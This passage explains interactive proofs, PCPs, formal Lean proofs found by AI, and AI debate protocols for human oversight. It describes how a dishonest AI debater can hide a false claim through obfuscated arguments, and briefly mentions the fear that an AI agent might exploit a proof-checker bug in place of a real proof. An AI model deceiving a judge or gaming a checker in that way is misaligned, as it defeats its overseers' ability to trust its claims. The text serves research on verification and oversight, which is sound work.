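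- Completeness: if $x \in L$, some prover makes $V$ accept with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if $x \notin L$, no prover makes $V$ accept with probability above 1/3.

The prover may have unlimited computing power. The exact fractions don't matter, because the verifier can repeat the protocol and take the majority result.

An NP certificate is an interactive proof with one message, no coin tosses and no errors. Letting the verifier ask questions adds no power unless it also tosses coins, because otherwise the prover could work out every question in advance and send the whole conversation as an ordinary certificate.

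The standard first example is proving that two graphs differ in more than the names of their vertices. A list matching up the vertices can prove that two graphs are the same apart from the names, but the obvious way to prove that they differ is to check every possible matching, and for 100 vertices there are about $10^{158}$ of them.

Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to prove that two graphs are different with one question. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs, shuffles the names of its vertices and asks the prover which graph it came from. Suppose the first graph is the dinner party from earlier, where four of the five guests form a ring of conflicts and Eva gets along with everyone. The second graph also has five guests and four conflicts, but three guests all dislike each other and the other two dislike each other. However the verifier shuffles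 the names, the prover can always answer correctly by checking for a triangle of conflicts.

If the two graphs were the same, a shuffled copy would be equally likely to have come from either. Even an all-powerful prover could only guess, and would get 20 questions in a row right less than once in a million attempts. The verifier has to keep its coin toss secret. Babai's verifiers reveal theirs, but Goldwasser and Michael Sipser later proved that such verifiers can check the same problems with somewhat longer conversations.

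### The sum-check protocol

Much more powerful protocols come from polynomials. Take the formula "$x_1$ or $x_2$", which three of the four assignments satisfy. The polynomial

$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$$

is 1 for each of these three and 0 for the other, so its values over all 0–1 inputs add up to 3. The sum-check protocol lets a prover convince a verifier of this total. The verifier evaluates $g$ at only one point, which doesn't have to consist of 0s and 1s.

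All arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 101. The prover first leaves $x_1$ as an unknown $X$, sums over only $x_2$, and sends the result, $g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X + 1$. The verifier checks that the values of this polynomial at $X = 0$ and $X = 1$ add up to 3, then picks a random number, say 5. Since $X + 1$ is 6 at $X = 5$, the prover must then show that $g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 6$. The prover sends $g(5, Y) = 5 - 4Y$. The verifier checks this polynomial in the same way, picks another random number, say 7, and computes $g(5, 7)$ itself.

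Now suppose the prover claims the total is 4. The values of $X + 1$ at 0 and 1 add up to 3, so the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as $2X + 1$.

| Step | True claim: 3 | False claim: 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's first polynomial | $X + 1$ | $2X + 1$ |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Its value at 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Prover's second polynomial | $5 - 4Y$ | $5 + Y$ |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
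| Its value at 7 | −23, which is 78 modulo 101 | 12 |
| Verifier's own value of $g(5, 7)$ | 78, so it accepts | 78, so it rejects |

The verifier rejects any polynomial of degree above 1, and two different polynomials of degree at most 1 agree at no more than one of the 101 possible values. A false first polynomial therefore leads to a true claim in the next step with probability at most 1/101. The second step adds at most another 1/101, so any prover that starts from a false total succeeds with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. A larger prime makes this probability as small as we want.

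The method extends to any SAT formula. As in OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm, $g$ is the product of one polynomial per clause. Its sum over all assignments is the number of satisfying assignments, so a total of 0 proves that the formula is unsatisfiable. For a formula with 100 variables and 427 three-term clauses, the prover sends 100 polynomials with fewer than 1,400 coefficients in total. With a prime just above $2^{100}$, the polynomials take up less than 20 kilobytes, and the chance of accepting a false total is about one in $10^{27}$.

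Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan used this idea in 1990 to show that every problem in coNP has an interactive proof. Unsatisfiable formulas probably have no short certificates in general, so interaction seems to let the verifier check claims that have no short written proof.

### IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP

Adi Shamir soon extended the method to PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE contains NP, coNP and the entire polynomial hierarchy. One of its hardest problems is to decide which player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. To force a win, the first player needs a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on until the game is won.

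In such a statement, a sum can stand for "there is" and a product for "for every". But each product can double the degree of the polynomials, so after 100 products the prover's messages would be far too long. Replacing $x^2$ with $x$ after each step keeps the degrees low. This doesn't change the polynomials' values at 0 and 1, the only inputs that matter, because both numbers equal their own squares. The verifier checks each replacement with another random number.

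Conversely, an algorithm with polynomial memory can go through every possible conversation one at a time and calculate the best prover's chance of success. The class IP of problems with interactive proofs therefore equals PSPACE. Quantum messages allow a much shorter conversation. Aaronson reports that Yupan Liu recently proved that two are enough for all of PSPACE.

The verifier can check still more with two provers who cooperate but can't communicate during the questioning, because it can ask both about the same detail and compare their answers. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that MIP, the class of problems with such proofs, equals NEXP, whose "yes" answers have exponentially long certificates that take exponential time to check. The provers in effect look up entries in one of these certificates. A single prover could adapt later answers to earlier questions, but when there are two, a prover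 who does this risks contradicting the other, who hasn't heard those questions.

Perfect play in generalized chess probably has no short certificates, but it belongs to NEXP, so two all-powerful provers could convince a polynomial-time verifier that White can force a win. Theorists have proved that NEXP is larger than NP, so two provers let a fast verifier check more than it can with certificates. Whether one prover is enough for this is still open, because nobody has ruled out that NP equals PSPACE. Fortnow cites the belief that PSPACE and NEXP differ as strong evidence that a second prover adds power.

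These methods don't work if the computation consults an oracle that the verifier can't inspect. In the sum-check example, the verifier had to evaluate $g$ at 5 and 7, but an oracle that answers yes-or-no questions has no value at those points. Adam Bouland and colleagues recently constructed an oracle for which some problems that a quantum computer solves quickly have no interactive proof, although all such problems have one without oracles. Fortnow notes that this result, combined with other recent work, gives the first oracle that separates IP from MIP, which settles a question from his 1989 thesis. The limitation matters for AI because a person's judgment is an oracle of this kind, as Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate*.

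### Checking a proof by reading a few bits

Sampling a few places in an ordinary certificate is a poor check. If an assignment violates one clause out of a million, a verifier who looks at 100 random clauses misses the error 99.99% of the time. The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proofs") theorem shows that every problem in NP has a polynomial-length proof format that avoids this weakness. The verifier tosses $O(\log n)$ coins and reads a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. It always accepts a correct proof of a true claim and rejects every purported proof of a false one with probability at least 1/2.

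Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved the theorem in 1992. Johan Håstad later reduced the number of bits the verifier reads to three. His verifier accepts a false claim only slightly more than half the time, but it occasionally rejects a correct proof.

A simpler format with very long proofs shows how this is possible. The prover replaces an $n$-bit certificate $u$ with a table that has one entry for every set of positions in $u$. The entry is 1 if $u$ has an odd number of 1s in those positions and 0 otherwise. The tables of any two different certificates differ in exactly half their entries. For example, 1011 and 1010 differ in one of their 4 bits, but their tables differ in 8 of 16 entries.

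The verifier must first test whether the table has the right form. In a genuine table, adding the entries for two sets modulo 2 gives the entry for the set of positions that belong to exactly one of them. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that testing this rule on random pairs of sets detects bad tables. Each test reads three bits. If at least 10% of the entries would have to change to make the table genuine, the table fails each test with probability at least 10%.

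Next, the verifier checks that $u$ satisfies the conditions of the problem. Suppose these are 1,000 equations modulo 2, each of which fixes the sum of some bits of $u$. The verifier tosses a coin for each equation and adds up the equations whose coins land heads. If any equation is false, the sum is false with probability at least 1/2, for the same reason that Freivalds' test works. The left side of the sum is again a sum of some bits of $u$, so the verifier can read it from one entry of the table. NP-complete problems also need products of two bits, for which the prover supplies a second table.

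This format needs at least $2^n$ entries. The PCP theorem keeps the proof polynomial in length by replacing the tables with values of low-degree polynomials. The theorem was the basis for many limits on approximation.

### Provers that can do the work

The classical theorems place no limit on the prover's power. To prove that the 100-variable formula is unsatisfiable, the obvious honest prover adds up about $10^{30}$ terms before it sends the first polynomial. For the formula about Pythagorean triples, it would have to add up about $10^{1127}$ terms. A short conversation could replace the 200-terabyte proof, but nobody could carry out the prover's computation.

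In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum proposed doubly-efficient proofs, in which an honest prover does only polynomially more work than the computation itself and the verifier does much less than the computation. Their protocol covers circuits with a regular layout, so that the verifier doesn't have to read a full list of the gates. If a circuit has $S$ gates in $D$ layers and an input of length $n$, the verifier takes about

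$$(n + D) \cdot \mathrm{polylog}(S)$$

steps, where polylog means a fixed power of the logarithm. The protocol starts from the claimed output and works backwards. A polynomial describes the gate values in each layer, and its value at any point is a sum over the gates in the layer below. Sum-check turns a claim about one layer into a claim about a random point of the next. At the bottom, the verifier knows the input and can check the last claim without help.

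The method is useful only for computations with far fewer layers than gates. Matrix multiplication is especially suitable. Justin Thaler showed in 2013 that a prover who has already multiplied two $n \times n$ matrices needs about $n^2$ further steps to prove the result. For $n = 10{,}000$, this adds well under 1% to the work of multiplying the matrices by the school method.

Interactive and probabilistically checkable proofs are sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Succinct arguments are sound only against provers with realistic computing power, but the verifier has much less to read. Joe Kilian's 1992 method starts from a probabilistically checkable proof. The prover first commits to the entire proof with a hash function, so that it can't make up bits after learning which ones it has to reveal. It hashes the blocks of the proof in pairs, then hashes the results in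 pairs, and so on, until one short value is left, which it sends to the verifier. If the proof has a billion blocks, the prover can later reveal any block along with about 30 hash values that tie it to the commitment. With 32-byte hashes, that adds less than a kilobyte per revealed block. To change a block after committing, the prover would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which should be infeasible.

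Micali removed the interaction by using a hash of the commitment to determine which positions to check. Anyone can then verify the finished proof without contacting the prover. But a dishonest prover can secretly try one false proof after another until the hash gives positions that don't reveal the error. An error rate of one in a million, which is acceptable in an interactive proof, is therefore too high here, so designers aim for about one in $2^{100}$.

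Chen and colleagues note that succinct arguments are already widely used. Some of the shortest take only a few hundred bytes but rely on elliptic curves, and an attack on those curves could let someone forge proofs of false claims. Arguments that rely only on hash functions are longer but avoid this risk.

### Proving that a neural network ran as claimed

A neural network consists mostly of matrix multiplications in a modest number of layers, so it suits these methods fairly well. The company that runs it can publish a commitment to its weights, the numbers the network learned in training, and attach to each answer a proof that a network with those weights produced it. The proof can also be zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing else about the weights. This idea comes from Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's paper.

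Proving that a network was run correctly takes much more computation than running it. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system zkLLM could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. A data-centre graphics processor can do the run itself in around a second, so proving it takes several hundred times as long or more. Newer systems may have reduced this overhead. Most of the extra work comes from committing to large amounts of data and proving every rounding step and every operation that isn't simple addition or multiplication, rather than from the matrix products.

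A verifier that has the weights can use a much faster check. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$. The verifier picks a secret random row vector $r$, computes $s = rW$ once, and keeps both. When somebody claims that $Wx = y$, the verifier compares $ry$ with $sx$. If $W$ has 10,000 rows and columns, each check takes 20,000 multiplications instead of 100 million. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh used this variant of Freivalds' test in 2018 to let a small trusted processor check the work of a fast untrusted one.

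All of these methods certify the execution, not the truth of the answer. Suppose a network takes a contract as input and outputs "no errors". A valid proof establishes that the network with the published weights produced that output from that contract. The proof is just as valid if the contract does contain an error, because it concerns only the network's arithmetic. Such a proof is still useful to customers who suspect that a provider has substituted a cheaper model or altered the output.

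## Machine-checked proofs found by AI

A formal proof certifies the claim itself, unlike a proof that a network ran correctly, which can accompany a wrong answer. A formal proof is a list of statements in a precisely defined language, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program can check it line by line without any knowledge of the subject.

### Proof search as an NP problem

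The question "does this statement have a formal proof of at most $n$ symbols?" is in NP. The certificate is the proof, and the verifier checks each line. The instance includes the limit as a string of $n$ ones, which allows the verifier time polynomial in $n$. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer the question when proof length is unlimited.

The problem is also NP-complete, because SAT reduces to it. We translate a formula into the statement "some values of the variables make this formula true". If a satisfying assignment exists, writing it down and evaluating each clause gives a short proof. If none exists, the statement is false, so a sound proof system has no proof of it.

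In March 1956, 15 years before Cook's paper, Kurt Gödel asked about this problem in a letter to John von Neumann. Gödel imagined a machine that decides, for any formula $F$ of first-order logic and any $n$, whether $F$ has a proof of length $n$. Let $\varphi(n)$ be the number of steps the machine needs for the worst $F$. Gödel asked how fast $\varphi(n)$ must grow for the best possible machine.

Trying every string takes exponential time. With 50 different symbols and $n = 1000$, there are about $10^{1699}$ strings. But Gödel thought that $\varphi(n)$ might grow only like $n$ or $n^2$. A machine could then replace a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, because if it found no proof for a large enough $n$, there would be no point in thinking further. In modern terms, $\varphi(n)$ can be polynomial only if P = NP. No reply from von Neumann is known, and complexity theorists learned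 of the letter only in the 1980s.

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems. Fortnow recalls on Computational Complexity that theorists joked that a proof of P = NP would earn all $7 million, because it would also lead to proofs for the other six. AI systems have since found proofs for two of the seven problems without a proof that P = NP.

### What the kernel checks

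Most of these systems write their formal proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove code correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

Lean treats every statement as a type and a proof of it as an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To prove "if A and B, then B and A", we write a function that takes a pair and swaps its parts. A small program called the kernel computes the type of the result, "B and A", and compares it with the claim. If the function returned the pair unswapped, the types would differ and the kernel would reject the proof.

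Long proofs use the same kind of check millions of times. People rarely write out every step themselves, and instead use programs or AI models to generate the steps. Lecture notes from MIT call this "untrusted search", because only the kernel, the program that checks the steps, has to be correct. As with any NP certificate, the check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof.

The kernel also accepts proofs that use extra axioms, so someone could "prove" a theorem by declaring it an axiom. Checkers therefore list every axiom a proof depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three axioms.

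A bug in the kernel would be more serious. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so accepting one false proof could be enough to prove everything. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in such bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people feared that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof, but Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to.

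One defence is to check each proof with several independently written kernels, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker formally proved to be unable to accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes standard set theory, but it covers proofs designed to deceive the checker as well as honest mistakes.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files and also covered the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions.

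Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that by that evening every file had compiled and two independent kernels had accepted the full proof. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified both the statement and the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the code themselves. That same day, Michael Rubinstein finished a separate set of checks on computers at the University of Waterloo.

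On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version they had rewritten with Claude. It proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version passed six kernels the next day.

| Proof | Checker | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 17 million lines | nanoda | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
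| 17 million lines | con-leche | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| 76,000 lines | Six kernels and a comparison of the statements | 5 hours |

The check of the shorter proof took longer partly because it included Lean's own kernels, which use only one thread.

The shorter version also illustrates Gödel's question. It proves that the answer is "yes" for any limit that allows 76,000 lines. To show that no proof fits in 10,000 lines, we would have to rule out every proof of that length, and there is no obvious short way to do so.

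People will take much longer to understand the proof than computers took to check it. Rubinstein drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November version reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 further statements in classical terms, but it doesn't prove any of them outright and refers to the Lean code for some of what it needs.

### The cost of finding and the cost of checking

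Claude wrote 14 million tokens to find the core of Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm. That is roughly ten million words, which would take a person about 700 hours to read. Readers can trust the result without reading them because Anthropic released a Lean proof with the paper. The paper's page on Hexagon, a preprint site, describes human understanding of the paper as covering "some parts".

The most detailed figures for the time and money spent finding a proof come from an earlier result. In September, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. *No. 025* (Torres, 2026), a newsletter that cites Quanta Magazine, reports that the search used 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, or about 100 years of work for one agent. Gasarch cites press reports that the search cost around $15 million.

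By comparison, nanoda used about 37 thread-hours to check the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and con-leche used less than four. A rented machine could run either check for a few dollars. The comparison is rough because the theorems differ, but it suggests that checking a proof can cost less than a millionth as much as finding it. The gap was only about twofold for the Pythagorean triples because that proof had to record the work on every case. Most of what an AI system tries while searching never appears in the final proof.

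Checking still needs substantial hardware. When Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He succeeded on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also had to isolate the code, because compiling AI-written Lean code can run programs that delete files. The independent kernels avoid this danger by checking an exported copy of the proof, which is plain data.

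Anthropic and OpenAI each have a Lean proof that VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson considers these proofs to meet a much higher standard of certainty than journals normally require. Formal proofs in complexity theory can be especially laborious because they must justify running times that people take for granted. In his Computational Complexity post *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes trying to formalize a short classic proof with Claude. The clever argument about probabilities was fairly easy. Proving that a Turing machine can combine a few strings of bits in polynomial time was much harder, though Fortnow had found this too obvious to mention in his written version. Before he published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a major result in complexity theory, that randomness adds no power to algorithms with very little memory.

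### Does the formal statement say what the paper says?

A kernel establishes that a proof proves a particular formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$, $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody can prove it because it is false.

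A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. If we required $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be greater than 0 and less than 1, no whole numbers would qualify. The theorem would then be trivially true, and the kernel would accept a very short proof.

For the Riemann hypothesis this risk is small. The formal statement is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll published it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof. The statement, a few lines long, is that the zeta function is zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, or at points with real part 1/2. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly this statement.

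Other statements depend on far more code. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what its statement means, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, because if a faulty definition left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof should exist.

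Sometimes the Lean code covers less than the paper. Buzzard estimates that the code doesn't state the main theorem for about 38 of the 290 theorems OpenAI released with Lean code in October. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more. Papers without any Lean code are riskier, and three have already been retracted because of a sign error.

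In the milder case of the ETH refutation, OpenAI's Lean theorem gives a weaker bound on the running time than its paper does. Szeider checked the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with that bound. The bound is still subexponential, so the Lean proof refutes ETH, but it doesn't certify the exact exponent in the paper.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, object to a different inference, from a correct Lean proof to a correct paper. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that

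$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1.$$

ChatGPT factored the left side as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because this product equals −1 at $x = 0$, where the left side equals 1. When asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Lean verified the theorem, but the original argument is still wrong.

They found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. Another bound differs in its form and its proof. If an AI system only has to produce something that Lean accepts, it can repair or replace the written argument. They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. This is a worst-case result, and an expert can still compare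 one statement with its formal version.

Bastounis and his co-authors accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and they do not say that the paper is wrong. Gasarch, who mentions their argument on the blog Computational Complexity, agrees that the main risk is in translating mathematics into Lean. He expects people to read the proofs, fix them where necessary and write clearer versions, but warns that this will take time. Aaronson, writing about VP ≠ VNP, has no patience with people who call a proof fallacious because its Lean version differs slightly from the paper.

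These positions are compatible. The Lean proof certifies the theorem, even where it differs from the paper. But anyone who wants to use the lemma with four derivatives elsewhere has to check the paper's argument, because the Lean version needs five.

### Proofs about programs

The same tools can prove that a program meets its specification on every possible input, which finite testing cannot do when there are infinitely many inputs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can settle such questions for every program. But whoever writes a program can supply a proof with it, and the kernel then only has to check the proof.

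Until recently, machine-checked proofs were rarely worth the effort. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the code, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of code. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) cites these figures and argues that AI models could remove much of this work, because the form of a proof hardly matters once the statement is right.

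*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) applies this approach to cryptographic software in commercial use. Tools translate the code from the programming language Rust into Lean, libraries supply the mathematical definitions that the code should match, and two AI systems write the proofs. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so a mistake by the AI systems can't make a false theorem pass. However, a mistake in the translation or the definitions could still make a true theorem irrelevant to the real program.

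| What the proof assumes | How a proved program could still fail |
|---|---|
| The specification is complete | A "sorting" program returns an empty list, which is always in order |
| The Lean version matches the source code | The translation handles very large numbers differently |
| The compiler is correct | The machine code does something else |
| The processor behaves like its model | A hardware fault changes a bit |
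| Only the properties in the theorem matter | The output is right, but the time it takes reveals a secret key |

To rule out the sorting mistake, the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

Further proofs can replace some of these assumptions. Slides from Lean (2026) describe Kraken, a model of common x64 processors for proving facts about machine code. It covers programs that run one step at a time and use ordinary registers and memory. Claude Code wrote the Axon compiler in Lean, along with a proof that the code Axon generates is correct. In *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean*, Levine (2026) calls it "a wee bit aggressive" to claim that such proofs make testing unnecessary. Tests run the actual program on an actual processor, so they can reveal false assumptions in the proof.

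## Proof protocols for the answers of AI systems

If a task has an exact specification, a programmer can write a small verifier for it by hand, in ordinary code, and train a model to attach a proof to each answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call such a model a self-proving model in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*.

### Models trained to prove their answers

Their experiment uses the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides both of two given numbers. For 84 and 30 it is 6. To prove an answer $y$ for the numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$, the model supplies two whole numbers $a$ and $b$, and the verifier checks that $y$ divides both inputs and that

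$$a x_1 + b x_2 = y.$$

Here $a = -1$ and $b = 3$ work, because $-84 + 90 = 6$. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides every sum $84a + 30b$, including 6, so no common divisor exceeds 6. The wrong answer 12 fails because it doesn't divide 30. The wrong answer 3 divides both numbers, but it has no proof because every sum $84a + 30b$ is a multiple of 6.

Amit and her co-authors trained small language models, with 6.3 million parameters, on numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

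| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None attempted |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that also show intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model generated its own proofs and learned from those the verifier accepted. This method needs no worked examples, but it took four million training iterations, compared with 100,000 for the other two. The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to compute $a$ and $b$. Models trained on only the first few steps also proved answers that take more steps, so they had learned to do more than copy the steps.

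The verifier's soundness is a worst-case guarantee. Its designer proves it from the verifier's code, so it covers every input and every prover, including one that knows the code and has unlimited computing power. The ability to prove answers is a property of a particular trained model, and training can only make it good on average. A model is $\beta$-self-proving if the verifier accepts with probability at least $\beta$ when the input comes from a fixed distribution. If the verifier wrongly accepts with probability at most $s$, the model's answers are correct with probability at least $\beta - s$. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025), the conference version of the paper, is named for this difference between the verifier and the model.

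On unfamiliar inputs, a model may stop producing valid proofs, but the user will notice because the verifier will reject the invalid ones. A rejection is only weak evidence that the answer is wrong. In the second row of the table, the verifier rejected 39.7% of the answers, and about 97% of those were correct but had invalid proofs.

So far, each task needs its own verifier and its own trained model. Language models are now commonly trained on automatically checked rewards, a practice that Amit and colleagues regard as an implementation of their reinforcement learning method.

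### Debate in front of a judge

No one can write a verifier by hand that checks whether a legal contract is well drafted. Theorists model such tasks as computations with a human oracle, and they look for protocols that need only a few of the person's answers. The sum-check protocol doesn't work with such an oracle.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They proved that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

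One way to see why is to take a computation that uses little memory but runs for $2^{100}$ steps, some of which ask the person a question. The first debater, Alice, claims that it ends in "yes". She writes down the memory's contents at the halfway point, which splits her claim into two: that the first half of the run leads to this state, and that the second half leads from it to "yes". If her original claim is false, at least one of these is false, whatever state she names. The second debater, Bob, picks a false half, and Alice names the state at its midpoint. After 100 rounds a single step is left, which the judge checks, asking the person if necessary. If Alice's claim is true, she can always name the true midpoint, so whichever half Bob picks is also true and the final check succeeds.

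The converse holds for the same reason as for interactive proofs. The halving argument works for any oracle because it uses the oracle only to check the last step. A proof with one prover does not work for every oracle, so this generality depends on having a second debater.

But Alice has to run $2^{99}$ steps to name the first midpoint. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras therefore introduced doubly-efficient debate, for computations that both debaters can carry out. Alice writes down all $T$ steps, including what the person would answer to each question. Bob repeats the work and points to the first step he disputes, and the judge checks only that step. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages and Alice says each is acceptable. If Bob objects to passage 637, the person reads only that passage. Each debater does about $T$ steps of work, and the judge needs at most one answer from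 the person.

This assumes that the person would always give the same answer to the same question. If answers vary, Alice has to state the probability of a "yes", and the judge has to repeat the question to test her figure. The number of repetitions depends on how much errors in these probabilities can affect the final result. Suppose that changing the probability of each answer by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the probability of the final "yes" by at most $K\varepsilon$. Errors of about $1/K$ can then matter, and detecting one takes on the order of $K^2$ questions. If the computation picks one of 100 passages at random and returns the verdict on it, $K$ is 1. If it accepts only when all 100 verdicts are favourable, $K$ is 100, because $(1-\varepsilon)^{100}$ is about $1 - 100\varepsilon$ for small $\varepsilon$. The judge would then need around 10,000 answers, which is more work than reading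 the contract.

### Errors that neither debater can find

Doubly-efficient debate also requires Alice to write out her whole argument. For a large program, this means documenting how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any objection. Expanding only the disputed parts, as in the 2018 protocol, would take much less work, but then Bob has to know which part to dispute.

Beth Barnes described in 2020 how a debate between two AI systems can fail to expose a false claim. Suppose Alice claims that a 1,000-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 500-digit primes. She divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the square root, into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a fast primality test, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false. He can't tell which one without locating the factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If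 he guesses, Alice splits the chosen interval into ten again, and over some 500 rounds he has practically no chance of ending at the factor. Alice's strategy works even though she doesn't know where the error is either.

This is the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also arose unplanned in Barnes's experiments. The judge can't simply reject arguments of this form, because an honest Alice could make the same argument about a number that really is prime.

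In prover-estimator debate, Alice still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. In the next round she splits that subclaim, and Bob estimates its parts. She gains if his new estimates show that the old one was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if they show the opposite. In the last round the person's judgement replaces Bob's estimate. At the start Alice also receives a reward that depends on how well her answer agrees with Bob's estimate for the whole claim.

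Bob can answer the false primality argument by saying that exactly one interval contains a factor and that each interval is 90% likely to contain none. Alice can't tell the intervals apart any better than he can, so she will probably pick one without a factor. The correct probability for that interval is 100%, so Bob is off by 10 percentage points. If she splits it into ten again, his error shrinks to one point. Alice earns very little because her rewards are proportional to his errors.

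### Stable arguments

Unfortunately, Bob can give the same reply to an honest Alice whose ten subclaims are all true and all necessary. His estimate for each is off by only 10 points, but together they imply that her conclusion is certainly false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for stable arguments. Let $z$ be the list of correct answers to the subclaims and $M$ the rule that combines them. The step is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every random list $z'$ in which each answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$,

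$$\Pr[M(z') \ne M(z)] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published studies support it, and 66 do. To overturn the majority, at least 17 of the 66 have to be wrong. If we choose 17 at random to be wrong, each of the 66 is wrong with probability 17/66 and the conclusion is always wrong, so $\rho$ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If all 99 studies had to support the claim, one wrong study chosen at random would be enough to make the conclusion wrong, and $\rho$ would be 99.

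For an argument with $d$ levels, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever Bob does. Conversely, for every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is as small as we like. The second part doesn't need stability. An unstable argument can make an honest Alice lose, but it doesn't help a dishonest one.

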